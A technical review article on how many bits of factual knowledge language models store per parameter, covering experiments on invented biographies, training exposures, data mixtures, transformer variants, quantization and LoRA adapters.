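Their paper instead emphasizes that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They contrast this with the linear relationship between facts and parameters in earlier work. The two results largely agree once we count the embedding table, which grows with the data because every entity has its own token. At 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. The dataset contained 700,000 bits, which would be over 150 bits for each parameter outside the table, so most of the information must have been in the table.

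An additional experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports counting all parameters, including those in the table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the mix from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The table makes up 99% of the model in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Based on the widths they report, the models store 2.17 and 1.81 bits per parameter, respectively. Capacity therefore stays roughly proportional to the total number of parameters, even when most of them are in the layers instead of the table. Basareh and colleagues didn't test biographies, and their largest model was smaller than the smallest one used by Allen-Zhu and Li.

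Both experiments use independent facts. When one fact follows from another, the data contain less information than the same number of independent facts would, but a model doesn't necessarily benefit. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on real entries from a table of companies. Some models had to name a company's legal representative when given the company, and the company when given the representative. A model with 41 million parameters did no better at this than when the reversed facts concerned different companies, so it seems to have stored the two directions separately. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a similar result in models with 35 million parameters, where biographies and question-and-answer pairs about the same invented people competed for capacity.

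Training settings may be part of the explanation. Basareh and colleagues tried data in which every relation was symmetric, so that half the facts followed from the other half. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these data required as wide a model as independent facts did. With broader tuning, a narrower model was enough. For now, it seems safest to apply the 2-bit figure only to facts that always appear in the same direction, from the name to the value.

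### Reciting a fact and answering a question

A model that correctly completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" may still be unable to answer a question about when she was born. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in 2023, in the paper for which they first created the biographies. They trained models on the biographies of 100,000 people and then trained them further to answer questions about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on questions about the other half. The models had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them, so they could learn the question format from the first half but had to get the answers from the biographies.

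When each person had only one biography, always with the sentences in the same order, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Neither a larger model nor longer training helped with the single biographies. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the data.

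To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the network's internal state at various points in a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name was due, when it was almost always right. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text, including the birth date, the university and the major. A question supplies only the person's name, which wasn't enough for the model to recall the employer. Birth dates fit this explanation, since they always came directly after the person's name and the models answered 33% of the questions about them correctly. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all the attributes as soon as the person's name had appeared.

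The 2-bit figure measures only recitation, because it is based on the loss on name and value tokens. In the 2024 experiments, the dataset with fixed wording also gave a ratio near 2, even though the model could use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions. Two models with the same measured capacity can therefore differ greatly in what users can learn by asking them questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore repeated the question test on the models trained with varied wording. They trained LoRA adapters on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. For each model, they tried adapters of several sizes and kept the best result, which is reasonable for finding out whether the knowledge is accessible at all. They then compared the share of correct answers with the share of attributes the model could complete in the original biographies. The two were close except in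 models right at the limit of their capacity, where accuracy on questions was lower by a factor of 1.2.

That factor refers to accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't calculate the corresponding loss in bits, which could well be smaller. If the probability of the correct university falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model may start giving a wrong answer, but it has lost only one of the 8.2 bits. So the test supports the claim that the models can use what they have stored, although nobody has measured 2 bits per parameter in answers to questions.

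### Could a 7B model hold all of Wikipedia?

The best-known conclusion from this work is that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. At 2 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li included the claim in the 2024 abstract. They removed it from the abstract of the ICLR version but kept it as a remark in the text, and in their conference slides they label it a prediction for a "sufficiently trained" model.

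The figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured in models with up to 0.5 billion parameters. Applying it to a model 14 times larger is an extrapolation, though a fairly modest one given how steady the ratio was over the sizes tested. It also assumes the favorable conditions of the experiment, in which each fact appears about a thousand times in the training data, without large amounts of irrelevant text taking up the model's capacity.

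The other figure in the comparison, the amount of knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, is an estimate. Wikipedia's statistics give 4.5 billion words for the English edition in February 2024. For textbooks, Allen-Zhu and Li looked at the catalogs of three large publishers and judged that 100,000 books would cover everything without overlap. At 160,000 words per book, that is 16 billion words, which brings the total to 20.5 billion. They believe these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they offer no measurement or calculation to support this.

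The claim thus requires the text to contain less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word. The sample biography in the paper has 54 words and, in a population of a million, contains about 55 bits, or roughly 1 bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and textbooks would contain 20.5 billion bits and need a model of about 10 billion parameters. They may be less dense, since they repeat facts and use many words for explanation. But much of what a textbook teaches doesn't fit into triples of name, attribute and value, and it's unclear how to count it. The prediction may be right to within a factor of a few, but the experiments can't confirm it. It also covers only facts, and storing the actual wording of the articles would take far more space.

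Lu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its size, and extrapolated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion triples, would take 1,000 billion parameters (excluding the embedding table) and 100 passes over the data. Part of the difference comes from training time, since their models kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. A larger part probably comes from the number of facts. 14 billion bits spread over 15 billion triples would be less than one bit each. If a triple carried 10 bits on average, Wikidata would require 75 billion parameters even at 2 bits per parameter.

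*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does the reverse calculation, using the facts a model has stored to estimate its undisclosed parameter count. It cites 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between knowledge and size, and that range alone would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on how often each fact appeared in training, which outsiders generally don't know.

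## How training time and data mix change the figure

A capacity experiment measures only what the model has learned, so the result depends on how many times each fact appears in training. If training ends early, or if the facts make up a small part of the text, the measured capacity falls below what the same network could hold. This is why the measured capacity for random sequences rose with the number of training steps. The effect is larger for invented facts.

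### A thousand exposures or a hundred

Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best ratios fell by about half, to roughly 1 bit per parameter, over the same range of model sizes.

A shortage of training steps doesn't explain the gap between the 1,000-exposure and 100-exposure runs. For 50,000 people, the 1,000-exposure runs took about 175,000 steps with 96 stretches of text per step. The 100-exposure runs used only 12 per step, which works out to about 140,000 steps. Training updated the weights nearly as often, but each fact appeared in only a tenth as many updates. The 100-exposure runs also needed careful tuning of the learning rate, which made little difference in the longer runs, so a low figure after brief training can partly reflect a poorly chosen learning rate.

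An exposure is one encounter with a fact during training, so the number of exposures can differ from the number of passes over the data. A thousand exposures took 1,000 passes over the fixed texts, 25 over the LLaMA2 versions, and less than one over the main biography dataset, whose wording keeps changing. All three gave ratios near 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, might include the capital of the United States a million times. The same pass might include an obscure person's birthplace only once.

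Allen-Zhu and Li also interpret their result as showing that models store rare knowledge, seen only 100 times in training, at 1 bit per parameter. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every fact in those runs had 100 exposures, whereas a rare fact in real text shares the weights with common facts and much other material.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a more realistic test, using models with 360 million parameters exposed to invented facts during ordinary pretraining. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and leveled off around 1,000. The agreement with the biography experiments is encouraging, although multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure bits. Studies of natural text have found much slower learning, perhaps partly because they count every mention of a person or place, including the many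 that don't state the fact in question.

### How fact capacity approaches its limit

Lu and colleagues measured how a model's capacity changed with training time. They used one fixed sentence pattern for each attribute in their table of companies, so every fact had one exposure per epoch (a full pass over the data). They counted capacity in facts instead of bits, as the largest number of facts a model could learn while completing at least 95% of them exactly.

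The linear relationship between capacity and model size, at a fixed number of epochs, extrapolated well. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, also predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. For a model of fixed size, Lu and colleagues fitted the formula

capacity after E epochs = C* − α × exp(−β × E),

where C* is the limit and α and β are constants. In this formula, each further block of training of the same length closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If 200 epochs halved the gap, for instance, 1,000 epochs would leave a thirty-second of it. The measured curve was nearly flat by about 1,000 epochs. As a check, they gave a model 10% more facts than C* and trained it for up to 3,000 epochs, and it still failed to memorize them all.

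With fewer than about 35 epochs of training, the models memorized almost nothing accurately. The 95% accuracy criterion probably exaggerates this, because a model that has narrowed every value from 1,000 possibilities to 10 has stored two thirds of the information but still gets most answers wrong. A smaller dataset doesn't necessarily help, because it also provides fewer training steps at the same number of epochs and batch size.

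The estimate that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to store Wikidata's 15 billion triples depends on these choices. It assumes near-perfect recall and 100 epochs of training, one-tenth of the number at which the curve flattened. It also assumes that the linear relationship holds for a model over 3,000 times larger than the largest one in the company experiments, and that the sampled facts are typical of the whole database.

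The estimate is 67 parameters per triple, or 0.15 bits per parameter if a triple carries 10 bits, so it probably describes models trained too little to reach their capacity. Lu and colleagues conclude that memorizing all public facts is "almost implausible" in ordinary pretraining, which usually makes only one pass over the data. That may well be right for obscure facts, but the number of passes is weak evidence, since one pass over the web can contain many exposures to better-known facts.

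The order of training also matters. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one type of fact and then another, the later facts overwrote much of what it had learned about the earlier ones.

### Mixing in facts that almost never repeat

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model stores from a set of useful biographies when irrelevant ones are mixed in throughout training. The useful biographies supplied one-eighth of the training tokens, and biographies of 100 million other invented people supplied the rest. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long as it would have without the irrelevant text.

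The irrelevant people appeared too rarely for a model to learn much about them. With 200,000 useful people, 100 exposures make 20 million biographies. Seven times as many from the other source make 140 million, or 1.4 per person on average. (The paper gives 0.2, apparently without the factor of seven.)

The amount the model stored about people in the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained for longer and tried two variations. In one, the irrelevant text repeatedly described only 1,000 people. In the other, it again described 100 million people, but every useful biography began with a special token. The last column of the table converts their factors into approximate bits per parameter, assuming that the model stores exactly 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures without irrelevant text.

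| Exposures of useful facts | Irrelevant text | Change from 100 exposures alone | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million people | 20 times lower | 0.05 |
| 300 | 100 million people | 3 times lower | 0.33 |
| 600 | 100 million people | 1.5 times lower | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 100 million people | 1.3 times lower | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1,000 people | None | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million people, useful text marked | 2 times lower | 0.5 |
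| 300 | 100 million people, useful text marked | None | 1 |

The factor of 1.3 understates the loss at 1,000 exposures because it compares against a baseline with only 100. Without irrelevant text, 1,000 exposures give 2 bits per parameter, so the loss at equal exposure is about 2.6-fold. The 1,000-exposure runs with irrelevant text took 80 times as long as the baseline, and Allen-Zhu and Li limited them to at most 200,000 people in the useful data to save computation.

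Poor tuning is unlikely to have caused the 20-fold loss, because Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately tried more learning rates where the results were bad than where they were good. Their measure of storage can't explain the loss either. At the start of a biography, there is a 7/8 chance that the person is irrelevant, and allowing for this adds 3 bits to the codelength of a useful name. With 200,000 people, that is only about 5% of the 57 bits per person.

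### Lack of room or slow learning

Most of the evidence suggests that irrelevant facts slow the learning of useful ones rather than permanently taking up capacity. If the irrelevant biographies had used up the capacity for good, more training on the same mixture shouldn't have helped, yet it raised the reading from 0.05 to 0.77. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning when they report the experiment, although their introduction calls it a loss of capacity.

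Forgetting between exposures could produce such a slowdown. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that a model learns a fact through many small updates, whose effect gradually decays unless the model sees the fact again. In the mixture, eight times as much text separates two appearances of the same person.

The distance between appearances can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as long when the other seven-eighths described only 1,000 people, and that did no harm. The two cases differ in how much the model has left to learn. A model soon memorizes the biographies of 1,000 people, which then hardly change its weights. The attributes of the 100 million people amount to about 4.8 billion bits, far more than these models could hold, so their biographies remain unpredictable and each one changes the weights in a new direction.

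The special token restored most of the lost capacity, even though the amount of irrelevant text and the gaps between exposures stayed the same. A plausible reason is that the two kinds of biography otherwise look alike. After an irrelevant person's name, the best prediction is an even spread over all possible values, and each irrelevant biography trains the model toward that spread. With the token, the model can give specific answers in marked text and use the even spread only in unmarked text.

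Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and recommend adding domain names to training text. The comparison is reasonable because the model had no prior information about which source was useful. But the experiment used only one token and two cleanly divided sources, while the web has millions of sites, many of which mix useful and useless text.

The experiment does not show how much capacity the irrelevant facts take up during training. A model may constantly hold traces of the last few thousand biographies and overwrite them with the next. Comparing the codelength of irrelevant biographies the model has just trained on with that of new ones would test this. The final level of useful storage is also unclear, because it was still rising between 600 and 1,000 exposures.

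The exact factors may not hold for other data. A later paper in the Allen-Zhu and Li series excludes junk data and unequal exposures from its capacity test because they introduce random effects that can depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted.

### Thresholds when the other text is worth learning

Real training text contains grammar, common phrases and other recurring patterns, which compete with facts for capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which mixing random facts with a structurally complex data source shifted a model's capacity between the two and caused abrupt changes in how many facts it learned. Even with extensive training, a model memorizes almost no facts until their share of the mixture passes a critical value, after which the number rises quickly.

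A frequency threshold can arise when facts compete with ordinary text for storage. Suppose that each of many invented facts appears once in 10 million tokens, so that using one bit of storage for a fact reduces the total loss by one bit per 10 million tokens. If the best remaining use of that storage on ordinary text reduces the loss by one bit per 5 million tokens, a model that minimizes its total loss stores none of the facts. If the facts become three times as frequent, storing them reduces the loss more than storing ordinary text does, and because they are all equally frequent, this becomes true of all of them at once. A larger model has already stored more of the common patterns, so it gains less from ordinary text and should start storing the facts at a lower frequency. A data mixture that teaches the facts to a large model can therefore fail to teach them to a small one.

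This argument can't explain the 20-fold drop in the biography experiment. The useful people there appeared about 100 times as often as the irrelevant ones, so a model that divided its storage to minimize the total loss would have used nearly all of it for the useful people.

Facts differ in frequency in real text, so the calculation predicts a cutoff instead of a single jump. The size estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* rely on such a cutoff.

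Even among facts, training doesn't necessarily divide the capacity well. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that a model gets fewer facts right than its capacity allows whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than it can hold. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear more often than others. As an extreme example, suppose a model has room for 5,000 bits and is trained on 1,000 ten-bit facts. It could store 500 of them completely and get half of the set right. If it used the same 5,000 bits to store 5 bits of every fact, it would give each correct answer a probability of only 1/32, or about 3%.

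They propose removing some of the training data, using only the training loss to decide what to drop. This reduced the number of facts and evened out how often each one appeared. On partly synthetic data with hard-to-predict facts, it raised accuracy to the capacity limit. They also trained a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. With the selected data, the model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

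The larger model had over ten times as many parameters as the small model with standard training but knew only 1.3 times as many of these facts. This is probably because it saw the facts too few times or used its capacity for other features of the text, not because it was too small to store more of them.

### Choosing the number of exposures

A sensible default for measuring capacity is 1,000 exposures per fact, with no other text in the mixture. The curve that Lu and colleagues measured flattens at about that point. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures in their experiment with bare triples and still found little more than 2 bits per parameter. Runs with 100 exposures take a tenth of the compute, but they mainly measure how quickly a model learns. With a small dataset, even 1,000 exposures may amount to few training steps, so Allen-Zhu and Li aim for at least 50,000 steps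 and reduce the batch size to get there.

A plateau across dataset sizes doesn't prove that a model is full. The models with 100 exposures also had a steady ceiling of about 1 bit per parameter over a 500-fold range of sizes, and someone who had only those runs could easily have mistaken it for the capacity.

The better test is to train the same model on the same data with two or three times as many exposures. If the stored total rises substantially, the model was undertrained. Each run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. Allen-Zhu and Li lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during a run, so a stored total that levels off near the end may only reflect smaller weight updates.

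The amount of information in the dataset also helps explain a model's errors. With 1,000 exposures, the biography models learned nearly everything when the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. If a similar model makes many errors on data with only 1 bit per parameter, it should have spare capacity, so the likely causes are too few exposures, poor settings or interference from other text. At 3 bits per parameter, errors are expected even after ample training. If tripling the exposures then doesn't change the stored total, the model has probably stored as much as that training procedure allows.

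## How architecture, numeric precision and adapters change the figure

The effect of a model's design also depends on the number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of transformer on their invented biographies. All of them stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but after 100 exposures, some designs stored clearly less than others.

### Transformer designs

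A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In GPT-2, the MLPs make up two-thirds of the layers' parameters, and many researchers regard them as the main store of facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by shrinking GPT-2's MLPs to a quarter of their usual size and by removing them. They also trained two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, which differ from GPT-2 in their MLPs, tokenizers and several smaller details. The table compares each design's bits per parameter with standard GPT-2's.

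| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with quarter-size MLPs | Same | Same |
| GPT-2 without MLPs | Same | More than 1.5 times lower |
| LLaMA and Mistral | Same, but slightly lower in models under 10 million parameters | Up to 1.3 times lower |

Removing the MLPs reduces the total amount stored because it removes most of the parameters. But the remaining parameters still hold about 2 bits each, so attention layers can store facts without MLPs. The experiment doesn't show how a model with both divides the facts between them.

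The facts don't seem to sit in separate layers either. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that they removed the last layer from some models near capacity and probed for the remaining knowledge. If each of 12 layers held a separate, equal share of the facts, eleven-twelfths should have survived, but the surviving share could be much smaller. They left the details out of the paper, so this is only weak evidence.

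The smallest LLaMA models have a slight deficit because they use a separate table to turn the final list of numbers into predictions, while GPT-2 reuses its embedding table. In a model with 4 layers and a width of 128, the layers have about 0.79 million parameters and, with GPT-2's tokenizer, one table has 0.42 million, so a second table makes the model a third larger. When Allen-Zhu and Li made LLaMA share a single table, the deficit disappeared, so the extra table had apparently added more to the parameter count than to storage. The effect is negligible in larger models, where the tables are a small part of the total.

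To find out why LLaMA fell behind at 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li changed it back toward GPT-2 one part at a time. In larger models, the cause was the gated MLP. An ordinary MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a nonlinear function σ and multiplies the result by a second matrix V, giving Vσ(Wx). A gated MLP multiplies x by two matrices, W1 and W2, applies σ to the first result, and multiplies the two results element by element before applying V, giving V(σ(W1x) · (W2x)). Replacing the gated MLP with an ordinary one brought large LLaMA models up to GPT-2's level, even though Allen-Zhu and Li tried three learning rates for the gated version and only one for the ordinary version.

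Very small models also needed GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a single token for a year such as 1991, whereas LLaMA's splits the year into four digits. The choice of nonlinear function made no noticeable difference.

Gated MLPs seem to slow learning rather than reduce how many facts a model can store, because the gap closes at 1,000 exposures. They also made training less stable. LLaMA and Mistral models with fewer than 100 million parameters sometimes failed to train in one of the two common 16-bit formats, while GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters trained in it without trouble.

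Gated MLPs can still be a good choice overall. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier work in which gated MLPs raised benchmark accuracy by about 1%, and estimate that the 1.3-fold difference they measured could mean 70% accuracy instead of 90% on the biographies. These findings are compatible because benchmarks mix many skills and facts of very different frequency.

A later paper in the Allen-Zhu and Li series compares architectures at 100 exposures because differences are easier to see there. It tries only two learning rates per configuration, and its measurements differ slightly from the original ones. Adding Canon layers, small components that mix information between neighboring tokens, restores the capacity without further tuning. Like other results at 100 exposures, these rank the designs by how fast they learn, not how much they can store.

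### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single one. A trained router sends each token to one or two of them. Most of the parameters are therefore not used for any given token, which saves computation but makes it unclear which parameters to count when calculating bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li used 32 experts per layer. In a layer of width d, attention has 4d² parameters and each expert has 2d², so the total is 4d² + 64d² = 68d². A token that goes to one expert uses 6d² of these, or 8.8%. Capacity per total parameter was 1.3 times lower than ordinary GPT-2's after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100.

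A 1.3-fold loss leaves about 1.5 bits per total parameter. Counting only the parameters used for one token would give about 17 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. Different facts must therefore use different experts, so storage should be measured against total parameters. At 1.5 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 8.8 billion are active for each token, could store about 150 billion bits, compared with about 18 billion for an ordinary model with 8.8 billion parameters.

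At 100 exposures, the results were similar whether each token was routed to one expert or two, and whether or not the experts had room for more than an even share of tokens. The sparse models needed higher learning rates than ordinary ones.

Mixture-of-experts models usually perform worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that storage is not the reason. That seems mostly right, but storage may contribute a little, since a 1.3-fold loss in capacity is equivalent to removing almost a quarter of an ordinary model's parameters. Their result covers only 32 experts per layer, so assuming the same loss for models with hundreds would be risky.

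### Looped models

A looped model sends its data through the same stack of layers several times before predicting the next token. Four loops require roughly four times the computation but add almost no parameters, so looped models can help separate computation from storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, again with 1,000 exposures. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether the data passed through the layers once or four times.

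More computation didn't let the model store more facts in the same weights or retrieve more from them. It could have in principle, since two bits per parameter is far below the 16-bit limit. The result is consistent with the finding that ordinary models store about the same number of bits per parameter whether they are deep or shallow.

Looping did help when a model had to combine pieces of knowledge. In one task, the model had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing down intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer model got 7.5% right in a single pass and 78% with six loops. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the six-loop model but has six times as many layers to store knowledge in, got 35%.

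The same paper describes larger looped models, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of real text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 41% after one loop and 67% after the four loops it was trained for. The weights were identical, so the additional 26 points came from using them better. Looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters also matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks, but the biography experiment suggests that this doesn't mean they hold as many facts.

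### Training in 16 or 32 bits

Numeric precision can change during training or afterwards. Morris and colleagues varied it during training. Going from 16 to 32 bits added 16 bits to every weight but raised the mean capacity by only about 0.3 bits per parameter, from 3.51 to 3.83.

All sixteen models stored more per parameter at the higher precision, by between 1% and 20%. The gain averaged about 0.2 bits per parameter in models with one layer and nearly 0.4 in those with four or eight. One plausible explanation is that 16-bit arithmetic makes training less accurate and that the rounding errors add up from layer to layer. The 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so very small adjustments can get lost. If this explanation is right, the 16-bit figure is lower because the models trained less well, not because their weights had too little space.

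### Quantization after training

Quantizing a model after training shows more directly how precise each weight must be to preserve the stored information. Quantization rounds every weight to one of 256 values for 8-bit weights, or one of 16 for 4-bit weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used a software package based on GPTQ, a method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the rounding errors. GPTQ estimates these errors from sample text, and they used the biographies of 1,000 people.

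Rounding the weights to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, even in models at their peak of 2 bits per parameter. These models therefore store a quarter of the 8 bits that each weight can hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These figures matter when a model has to fit into a given amount of memory. The table shows how many bits of facts one gigabyte of weights could store, ignoring the small overhead of the formats.

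| Format | Parameters in 1 GB | Bits per parameter | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.5 billion | 2 | 1.0 billion bits |
| 8-bit | 1 billion | 2 | 2.0 billion bits |
| 4-bit, rounded with GPTQ | 2 billion | 0.7 | 1.4 billion bits |

For a given file size, 8-bit weights store the most knowledge of the three precisions. A 4-bit model stores less than an 8-bit model of the same file size, even though it has twice as many parameters.

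The 4-bit figure comes from applying one quantization tool to models trained without rounding. It doesn't show that 4-bit weights can't hold 2 bits of knowledge each, which is half their limit. A model trained with rounded weights can adapt to the rounding and might find weights that preserve the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need such training, but they didn't try it or compare other quantization methods. The loss from 4-bit rounding also depended on the data. In the abstract datasets with numbered attributes, it was considerably larger when the values came from long lists or were long strings.

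Even for this tool, 0.7 is a lower bound on the knowledge that survives rounding. The formula adds up codelengths, and a confident wrong answer has a very long one. If rounding leads a model to give the correct university a probability of one in a million, the codelength for that answer is 20 bits, more than twice the 8.2 bits needed to write down the university without a model. In the total, such errors cancel out facts that the model still stores. Measuring again after making the rounded model less confident would show how much of the loss comes from these errors.

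Random sequences should be harder to preserve at 4 bits, because a model that holds 3.6 bits per parameter would have to use 90% of the weights' limit, compared with 45% at 8 bits. Morris and colleagues note that researchers have compressed language models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter without destroying their usefulness. This is consistent with their capacity figure, but a model compressed that far can no longer contain even 2 bits per parameter of its training data.

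### Quantizing models trained on real text

Models trained on real text usually tolerate 4-bit weights better than the biography models did. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) compares how well models recall facts before and after rounding their weights to 8 and 4 bits. Recall generally fell, especially in the smaller models of each family. But 4-bit versions were not always worse than 8-bit ones, a few models improved slightly, and no loss was large enough to make quantization impractical.

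The two findings come from different measurements. The biography models had been trained to store as many facts as they could, and the measurement counted every bit. A recall test checks only whether the right answer still ranks first, and many of the facts in such tests appear often in the training text. A model can become much less certain of a well-known fact and still give the right answer.

Quantization seems to damage a model's memory of exact wording more than its general ability. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports how often models could still reproduce training passages word for word afterwards. Eight-bit weights made almost no difference. In a model with 410 million parameters, a 4-bit format called NF4 removed nearly three-quarters of the verbatim memorization. The average number of tokens the model got right before its first mistake fell from 28 out of 32 to about 12.

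The same rounding raised the model's perplexity on general text by about 70%, or 0.77 bits per token. The paper treats this as losing a little under half of the model's capability, so memorization fell by more. Part of the difference arises because a passage counts as memorized only if every token is correct, so a small loss of information about each token can look like a large loss of memorized text. If per-token accuracy falls from 99.5% to 95%, the share of 32-token passages reproduced without a mistake falls from 85% to 19%.

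Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested numeric precision below 4 bits in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They used 27 publicly available compressed models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, and 429 rare English words such as "recondite". Each model had to define each word in one sentence and, in a separate test, write three sentences that included it. A program marked the definitions against lists of synonyms, and two language models checked its marking.

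At the lowest setting, about 2.6 bits per weight, nearly all models under 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression, though most could still put the word into a sentence. One model with a billion parameters went from 84% correct definitions to 48%, while the share of its texts that included the word barely changed. In full precision, it had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, but after compression it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Most models above 3 billion parameters lost less than 15% of their correct definitions at this setting. Standard 4-bit compression caused no significant damage in models with at least a billion parameters.

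Rounding affected rare words more than common ones. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 common words, and in all eight of the smallest models the losses were larger for rare words, with a significant difference in six. They had expected this because they assumed that a model stores frequent words with more redundancy, so rounding destroys rare ones first. The results are consistent with that assumption and with the biography experiments, in which facts with fewer exposures took up fewer bits. But nobody measured how many bits the models held about any word. Singh and colleagues also cite work on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters that found the reverse for facts, with larger losses on questions about popular subjects than about obscure ones.

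Model size doesn't fully explain the damage either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 68% correct definitions to 54%, and the 1.5-billion model fell from 87% to 29%. The 3-billion model stopped producing language, while the 7-billion model lost almost nothing. Two other models also became unusable, and versions of the same model from different suppliers gave different results. So how a particular file was compressed can matter as much as the number of bits.

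Perplexity, a general measure of quality, wouldn't have revealed this. Compression raised it by 45% in one of the models and 48% in another, but the first model lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%.

### How much a LoRA adapter stores

In a LoRA adapter, only the added parameters can store new knowledge. Suppose a frozen weight matrix has 192 rows and 192 columns, or 36,864 numbers. A rank-1 adapter learns one column and one row, 384 numbers in all. It multiplies them to get a full-size matrix and adds this to the frozen one. A rank-16 adapter learns sixteen such pairs.

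Tan and colleagues added adapters of several ranks to their GPT-style model with 2.2 million parameters and trained them on random sequences. Some adapters changed only the attention matrices, some only the MLPs, and some both. The table gives the bits stored per trainable parameter after three lengths of training. When they trained all the model's weights, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter.

| Adapter | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
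|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| MLPs only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Attention and MLPs, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| Attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Attention and MLPs, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

A large adapter stores nearly as many bits per parameter as a full model, while a small one stores noticeably fewer. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 multiplies the number of parameters by 16 and the total bits stored by about 23. Tan and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains 190 lists of numbers that are placed before the text like extra tokens. With about 36,000 parameters, it stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

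Tan and colleagues had to use shorter runs for larger models. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.2 and 2.0 bits per trainable parameter after 16,000 steps, and the smaller model's figure rose to 2.5 after 64,000. Adapters on three Pythia models stored only 0.7 to 1.3 bits. Tan and colleagues point out that the two smaller Pythia models started out especially poor at predicting random tokens. That can't explain the largest Pythia model's low figure of 1.3 bits, because it started out slightly better at this than the smaller Qwen model.

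### Placing the adapter on MLPs or attention

The three middle-sized adapters have almost the same number of parameters, yet after 256,000 steps the one on the MLPs stored 1.5 times as much as the one on attention. On the smaller Qwen model, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, more than four times the attention adapter's 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because an adapter on an MLP directly changes the numbers from which the model predicts the next token, while one on attention can only change how the model combines information from earlier positions.

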